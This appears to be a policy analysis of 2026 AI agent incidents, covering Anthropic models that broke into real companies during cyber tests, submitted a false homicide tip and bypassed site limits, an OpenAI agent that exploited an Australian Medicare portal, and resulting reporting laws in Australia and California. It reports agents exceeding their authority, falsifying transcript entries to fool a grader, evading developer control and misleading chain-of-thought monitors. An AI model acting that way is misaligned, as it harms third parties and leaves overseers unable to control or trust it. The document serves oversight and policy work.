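The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the PyPI run in isolation to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run itself, the model clearly identified a result as real in its reasoning only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

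Anthropic also restarted the run from shortly before the model committed to the malicious package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of attempts in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of attempts, roughly as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when Anthropic inserted a statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of attempts.

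Reminders about the limits of the task had a short-lived effect. The model stopped in 90% of attempts when a reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The other two models Anthropic studied closely don't fit the July account well either. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real company, but it assumed the company must be a permitted target. The research model investigated whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it was on a complete replica. It later decided to stop, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism" in July. But when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most attempts, so stopping may have been luck.

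Anthropic is surely right that a properly isolated test would have prevented all four break-ins. But the open connection explains only how the models reached real companies, not why they kept attacking after seeing good evidence that they were in real systems.

These experiments are limited because they used edited transcripts, which differ from the original situation, and because Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the answers. Anthropic was also studying its own products, although the results made it look worse than its first account had. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. OpenAI had set narrower dates for METR's work on the Hugging Face attack.

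In its September assessment, Anthropic revised its account of the harm as well as the cause. In July it wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. The September overview adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. But Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran the PyPI package belonged to security companies, which had installed it in isolated environments to inspect it.

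Anthropic tested new automated monitors that look for dangerous behaviour in a model's chain of thought after a run ends. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated also misled them. A record of network traffic would have shown the connections to real companies, whatever the model had written.

### The false tip and the visa applications

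After the cybersecurity review, Anthropic extended its search to tests in which the models were supposed to have internet access. It published the results on 9 October as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effect on the real world.

Most of the incidents involved a model that could not finish its task and worked around the obstacle. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the university's server to run the calculation there. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the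 model closed it by accident. Mythos 5 retrieved data from a state agency without paying the fee. This happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, not during a test.

The false tip had a different cause. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a site run for the Philadelphia police, had a form for information about an unsolved homicide. Claude claimed on the form that it had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank. The site's spam filter caught the message, so no investigator saw it.

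Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, for a total delay of 81 days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that the two sides met the next day, and that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the message in their records only after Anthropic had told them about it, so they could not have shortened either period.

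It is unclear whether the model went beyond its authority. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. A rule that requires a report only when an agent breaks its operator's instructions might therefore miss this case, even though police would want to know about it. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. That seems plausible, but a person reading the tip could not have known this.

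News reports differ on the dates of the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who said that an Anthropic model submitted 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, an article in its Greek edition, dates all 20 to 2026, with one in May and 19 in August.

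PJ Media's earlier date is somewhat more likely to be right because the outlet, though partisan, attributes its dates to an official, while HuffPost relies on other news reports. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, which was more than 13 months after the main batch if PJ Media is right, and between five and ten weeks after it if HuffPost is.

The harm was slight in either case. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that the applications were incomplete and the department never processed them. The applications may have come from the test with the practice form, but Anthropic did not name the agency that received that form.

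| Case | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins | From April 2026 | By 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | 19 in August 2025 or 2026, one in May 2026 | By 8 October | 8 October | By 10 October |

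Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. The White House's new task force replied that such notification is "not optional". Anthropic doesn't say when it notified the other agencies.

The company had already cut off live internet access for some higher-risk tests. In October it extended the cutoff to all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. This should reduce the number of such incidents, but it also makes the tests less realistic. The cutoff would not prevent a repeat of the state agency case, because that arose in an employee's ordinary use of the model.

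### The contractor's role

Irregular built all four exercises that ended in break-ins. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither knew about it until the July review. Either could have found it earlier by checking every route to the internet before the tests, or by reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards.

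Casar asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, and whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July. He had already asked about unusual activity in August, and complained that Anthropic's reply did not address it. The answer would show whether the detection lag was really three months. Anyone drafting a reporting law that specifies whose knowledge counts as discovery would also have to consider contractors' staff.

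Test incidents with Google's Gemini and with a Meta model also involved Irregular. A contractor that works for several developers is well placed to notice a fault that affects all of them, since each developer normally sees only its own tests. The contractor also has a commercial reason to leave any announcement to its clients. A reporting duty that applied only to developers would not require the contractor to warn its other clients or an authority.

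Anthropic treated the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. It has since set requirements that contractors must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. This is sensible from the point of view of an affected company, which has no reason to care which of the two firms left the connection open.

Outside testers can also report incidents themselves. The UK AI Security Institute announced on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute is a public body with no product to sell, so its readiness to publish is weak evidence of what a private contractor would do.

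### What companies publish and what they withhold

In its posts, Anthropic names most of the models, describes how each break-in unfolded and admits several of its own mistakes. It leaves out the names of the affected organisations, the exact dates of the break-ins and most of the transcripts.

Anthropic says it does not name organisations because names could expose weaknesses in their systems and because the organisations asked it not to. Both are good reasons while a flaw remains unfixed. They apply less well to the Philadelphia tip, which exposed no flaw in the police's systems, and the police published their own account on the same day as Anthropic's post.

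Journalists can also uncover a name that a company has withheld. *Изкуствен интелект заобиколи защитата и достигна до данни за избирателите в САЩ*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that Anthropic confirmed in late October that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach figures on registered voters in the US state of Georgia. Axios had reported the case first. Anthropic stressed that the figures were public totals and that Claude had not entered the voter registration system or taken any individual's record. This was probably one of the unnamed cases from 9 October. If so, a minor event became public as a story about AI and election data, and Anthropic had to explain it afterwards. It might have caused less alarm if the company had agreed a statement with the state and released it earlier.

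Anthropic withheld most of the July transcripts to protect the affected organisations. It promised to release one with light redactions, and has published the transcript of the PyPI run. Casar objected that without the logs, nobody outside the company could test its claim that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents. The September assessment offers some evidence for that claim, because one set of filters would have blocked the three main incidents and another would have blocked two of them. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, so Casar's objection stands until METR or somebody else repeats them.

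Casar also asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment, whom Anthropic had told, and what rules determine when staff must inform the company's leaders, the affected parties and the government. The answers would be more useful to a regulator than further detail about one attack, because they would show how many events are never made public. Anthropic's October post describes examples of such behaviour, which only partly answers his questions.

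Anthropic says it made its early errors because it wanted to disclose quickly, which led it to rely on the automated search that missed the fourth incident and limited the analysis behind its first explanation. OpenAI took longer over its full report, and outsiders complained about the wait. Anthropic's experience suggests reporting which systems a model entered separately from any judgement of the model's alignment. The affected organisations needed to know about the systems quickly, but the early judgement of alignment was reassuring and largely wrong, and nobody needed it within a week.

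Fear of prosecution gives OpenAI a reason to say little, and it may affect Anthropic too. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must open an investigation once a victim files a criminal complaint. That claim is too strong for many countries, where prosecutors often have discretion.

Anthropic has proposed some standards for voluntary disclosure. It urged other developers to search their own records, and it now publishes reports on model behaviour without waiting for its next system card, which accompanies a new model, or its next risk report, which appears every three to six months. In September it promised clear criteria for what it will report and when. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models,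 citing the recent incident disclosures.

For now each company decides how thoroughly to search for incidents and how serious one must be to publish. Comparing developers by the number of incidents they have announced is therefore risky, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than a company that searches none. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after the July announcements that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. An AI expert whom Reuters interviewed and Mint cites suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that they failed to detect or did not disclose. A company can easily miss an incident, as Anthropic did when its first search for exactly this kind of break-in failed to find the one from January.

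## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's review

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to the Australian government. Nobody noticed until August, when OpenAI found the break-in while searching its own records. On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent apparently took nothing sensitive, but the break-in pushed Australia towards compulsory reporting of agent incidents.

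### What the agent reached

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and testing and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. Its task, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated figures from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. When the portal blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks.

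*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email to the agency, which gives the most specific account of the access. The email says the model ran instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

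OpenAI told the public less. Its statement, which Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* carried in September, mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names but did not disclose that the agent had written anything to a government server. The assurance about patient records is probably sound, though, because it does not depend only on OpenAI's word. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* points out that the portal does not hold individual records.

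The agent also contacted three other public bodies: the health institute, Victoria's health department and New South Wales's crime statistics bureau. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, says the agent "gained access" to data from Services Australia and three other systems, which makes all four sound like break-ins. In September Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the other three contacts as entirely normal and limited to public information. That seems too generous for the institute, where the agent tried and failed to get data that was not public. The institute had good reason to want to hear about this near miss.

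### From the breach to the notice

Published accounts correctly date the breach to either 18 or 19 June, because the agent got in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in universal time. Emails that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI notified it on 10 September, the date Albanese had given, not in mid-September as some reports say.

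| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
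| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The largest part of the delay was the time OpenAI took to detect the breach. The company found it only because it was searching back through what it called billions of test and training runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face attack and might otherwise never have made.

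The email went to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that staff check this inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the message. OpenAI could have found a better channel, since Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

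The government was also slow to handle the breach. OpenAI had notified the affected agency, Services Australia, but had not reported to any authority, so the Signals Directorate heard only when Services Australia passed the news on. The officials in charge of national cyber security and AI safety waited another four days to hear. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

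### OpenAI's reason for waiting

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence at a hearing on 6 October. He described new internal measures against rogue agents, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Anthropic also appeared before the committee. Parliament had set up the committee on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). By then OpenAI had known about the breach for at least eight days, and it did not tell anyone in Australia for another three weeks.

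OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". This explanation has some merit. A search through billions of runs is bound to produce false alarms, and an agency that received all of them would soon stop reading them. Rushed explanations can also be wrong, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw much of its first explanation for its own break-ins. OpenAI's email, when it arrived, clearly explained what the model had and had not done.

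Checking the facts justifies a delay of a few days, but OpenAI took at least 29. The urgent fact was that the portal had a flaw anyone might use, and OpenAI could have reported that without knowing why the agent had acted as it did or what else it had touched. The agency confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, including a weekend and the day and a half before anyone read it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is even roughly right, four weeks was a very long time to leave the portal vulnerable.

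OpenAI had also moved faster in July, when it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's package software one day after noticing that agents had used it. Services Australia had the portal's records, which could have answered some of the questions that OpenAI was investigating alone. A short provisional notice in mid-August would have given the agency nearly a month more to repair the server and look for other intruders. OpenAI seems to accept some of this. In its written apology of 29 September, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it said it should have handled its response better.

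### Why existing law did not produce an earlier notice

No Australian law appears to have set OpenAI a deadline. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. That duty falls on whoever holds the information, in this case Services Australia, and the agent does not seem to have reached any personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within hours or days, but only those that affect their own assets. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* sets security standards for smart devices and requires businesses to report ransomware payments, neither of which was at issue.

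All these reporting duties fall on the organisation that suffers the incident, on the assumption that it will know first. They were written with ordinary hackers in mind, so there was no reason to require the intruder to report. In June, however, the victim's systems detected nothing, and only the company whose agent had broken in had a record of what happened.

Australia had no AI-specific law. In December 2025, the government shelved a plan for ten compulsory guardrails on AI (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). It changed course in July 2026, when Albanese promised national standards for AI companies. By 18 September, the proposed standards included a duty to report rogue AI incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). The public did not yet know about the Medicare breach, so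 the idea of compulsory reporting didn't come from it, but the breach made the idea much easier to defend.

Nobody has settled whether OpenAI committed a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police never opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. As the victim, the government could have made one, so the lack of an investigation is weak evidence that the access was lawful.

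### What the review recommended

The government commissioned a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the work with five other bodies, including the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, the agency that had missed the break-in. The government has kept the full report and its findings secret, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

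This makes it hard to judge how well the government's own defences worked. Marles said the report showed that Australia already had very good cyber protections. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, a brief and partly garbled summary, mentions findings that the agency's security fell short of current best practice. An earlier audit by the national audit office, ANAO, found that Services Australia was only partly effective at recovering from cyber incidents. The reviewers seem to have seen room for improvement, since their recommendations included stronger baseline defences, AI training for agency staff, and fewer government systems reachable from the internet.

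Three of the recommendations concern reporting and penalties. Under recommendation 3, the government should "consider" compulsory, time-bound reporting on matters including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Under recommendation 4, it should explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protecting AI developers and others who come forward. Under recommendation 8, it should consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

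The government said it accepted all 18 recommendations. Accepting a recommendation to consider something commits the government only to considering it, and, as EconoTimes notes, the published review creates no new duty. Albanese went further on reporting than the recommendation did. In CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, he lists compulsory reporting among the measures the government had accepted, but speaks only of "consideration" about criminal law.

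| Measure | Recommendation or announcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Recommendation 3: consider it | Promised by Albanese for a law that the government plans to introduce in 2027 |
| Protection for those who report | Recommendation 4: explore options | Under consideration, with some protection expected |
| Criminal penalties | Recommendation 8: consider options | Under consideration |
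| AI safety regulator | Albanese's announcement on 10 November | Promised as part of the same legislation |

The government also said it would consider six obligations for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
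- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first obligation covers development, which matters because the agent that broke into the portal ran on a model OpenAI was still testing. Rules that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

The new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their security obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to report quickly. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks. The government was already drafting the bills to create the regulator, Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*.

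The government has not said how many hours or days a company would have to report an incident, or when that period would begin. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. The government must also decide what counts as misaligned behaviour. Taken literally, the phrase could cover every test in which a model does something its developer did not intend, including tests designed to provoke such behaviour. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

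He did promise that the national standards would specify how companies must notify the government. The change is modest, but it would have helped in September, when the warning sat unread in a public inbox.

### Punishment and candour

Burke defended the idea of a new offence by saying no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded". Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to apply when a company's agent breaks in without anyone at the company wanting it to. A failure-to-prevent offence avoids this difficulty because the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. In the Medicare case, it might look at why OpenAI had let a model without its usual safeguards use the open internet, and why the company's monitoring had missed the breach for nearly two months.

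Some critics want tougher measures. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. Others worry that threatening executives with prison would drive away investment in data centres. Losing that investment would be a problem for the government, which hopes that companies will train models in Australia and so give it more access to them and more influence. OpenAI is already helping to build a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney. But the failure-to-prevent offence is aimed at companies in the review's wording, so the fear of prison may be premature.

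Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, raised a more practical objection by asking where the government would find people able to test models and investigate serious incidents. The society, which publishes Information Age, represents technology workers who would benefit from such jobs, but the question is fair. Services Australia needed penetration testers (people who check a system by attacking it) just to confirm the flaw OpenAI had described. Working out why an agent behaved as it did requires rarer skills, as METR's work on the Hugging Face attack showed.

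Criminal penalties also make companies more reluctant to report, because a developer that describes its agent's break-in to a regulator may be handing over evidence for its own prosecution. To address this, Recommendation 4 cites Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how authorities can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. These rules are a form of safe harbour, a promise that authorities will not, within stated limits, use a prompt and candid report against the company that made it.

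The parliamentary committee developed the idea in more detail in its final report, which has 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines for developers of the most capable models. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that under the committee's plan, regulators could not use a company's compulsory reports about possible unauthorised activity to penalise it, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found.

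This would protect a company less if a regulator could easily find the same evidence elsewhere. In the Medicare case, Services Australia had traces on its own server, but the agent's instructions and reasoning were in OpenAI's files. A regulator that had to set aside OpenAI's report might have struggled to show whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, unless it could demand those files separately. That may be an acceptable trade-off for early warning. It isn't clear whether the protection would also bind prosecutors, and companies will want to know that before they rely on it.

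The committee also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. For companies that train their models abroad, evaluators from the international network of AI safety institutes could fill this role. An evaluator at OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare breach in August, when the company's security team recorded it, but could have warned Australia only if the rules allowed evaluators to share what they had seen.

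None of the committee's recommendations changes the law by itself. The government expects to publish more details of its national standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce them in parliament in 2027.

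## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois

Unlike Australia, California already had a law on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that define a critical safety incident the same way.

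### Who must report, and what a report contains

The duty falls on frontier developers, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large", and has further duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

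A company that uses someone else's frontier model has no duty to report, nor does a contractor such as Irregular, which built the tests that led to Anthropic's break-ins. Members of the public may send in reports, but the state does not have to review them.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a near miss outside that definition, however dangerous it was.

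The law does not define discovery, so it does not settle whose knowledge counts, which is the difficulty that OpenAI's early warnings raise.

Fifteen days is also a long time in cybersecurity. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators in August that the average time attackers took to start exploiting a newly discovered flaw fell from about two months in 2018 to about five days in 2023. Her testimony appears in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing. A developer could comply with SB 53 and still leave a flaw that its agent had found open to others for two weeks, or longer, because the law does not require the developer to notify the affected organisation.

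A report needs only four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it involved internal use of a model.

The report does not have to name the victim, list the systems the agent entered or include any logs. If the developer learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to.

Cal OES keeps the reports confidential, and they are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may still share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymised, aggregate summary each year for the legislature and governor. The first summary may contain little because so few events meet the definition.

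A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company in that group, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

| Category | What the law requires | Does the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
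|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury | No |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
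| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

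These definitions exclude some very serious events. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft as compromised weights unless it led to an injury.

### The definition applied to the Hugging Face breach

Shortly after OpenAI's announcement in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with each element of the definition. They first ruled out the three categories that require actual harm. Their argument here is firm, because no account of the breach mentions an injury, and the known losses, including four private code repositories and the cost of rebuilding machines, are far below a billion dollars. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but the law counts loss of control only when someone is hurt.

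That leaves deception, which has several elements, and the breach would have to meet all of them.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and at the time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence for deception is now stronger because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified entries in their transcripts.

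Those agents were preparing to fool an automated grader. A grader that looks for cheating seems to be a form of monitoring. However, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so it is unclear whether the agents' preparations count as using deception "to subvert" monitoring.

The next element concerns the setting. SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the breach arguably meets this element. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better. KQED's reading would also exempt most of 2026's known agent incidents, because they happened during some kind of test.

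The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that the ability to hack autonomously makes an agent's actions potentially more consequential, but point out that most improvements in AI models do too. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address.

The breach did involve two types of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without human supervision and models evading their developer's control. The agents also coordinated the attack among themselves. But the definition also requires a material risk of at least 51 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the law sets no baseline for judging whether that risk has increased. More facts about the breach would help, but experts who had all of them could still disagree about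 whether it met the definition.

A smaller uncertainty concerns the research model behind most of the attack, which was very probably a frontier model in the legal sense. That status depends on the computing power used to train the model, and the law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning.

Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the definition requires knowledge that a report is supposed to produce. It often takes an investigation to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July, for example, its 15 days to report ended on 4 August, while the outside investigators were still working. They finished their visits on 16 August. OpenAI could honestly have decided by the deadline that it had nothing to report, and nobody outside the company could have disputed that.

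### What California officials concluded

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An agency spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this breach differed from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the company's own models carried out the attack.

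Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its full report and the outside investigators described the falsified entries. Unless OpenAI had told the state about those entries privately, his conclusion did not take them into account. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg in July that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it did not say which ones or what it had told them.

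The legislature's staff seem to have overlooked the deception category. Their briefing for the hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists incidents that developers must report as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and does not mention deception. The breach was plainly not reportable under that summary, but whether it was reportable under the actual text is a difficult question.

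Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is partly because reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has filed one. Her committee held a separate hearing on 27 October to review the law's results, according to its page *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

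California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. He may not need to decide whether it was a critical safety incident, because a large developer also violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own safety framework. That framework must cover the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. Bonta could ask whether letting the test continue after the warning in June was consistent with the framework OpenAI had published.

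In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law mostly requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

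The summaries of internal risk assessments can also inform the state of dangerous behaviour that falls short of a critical safety incident. Cal OES accepts them confidentially through the same cybersecurity centre that takes incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers must send them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty that applies only when a company assesses a risk can encourage it to assess less.

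### Why the threshold is so high

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI companies. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required them to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to undergo a yearly outside audit, and to have a way to shut their models down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill and dismissed the concerns behind it as "hypothetical".

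Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which KQED quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it also covers only the largest models.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around those recommendations in July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A press release from Wiener on an early version of the bill gave major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of what companies would have to report. That version might well have covered the Hugging Face breach.

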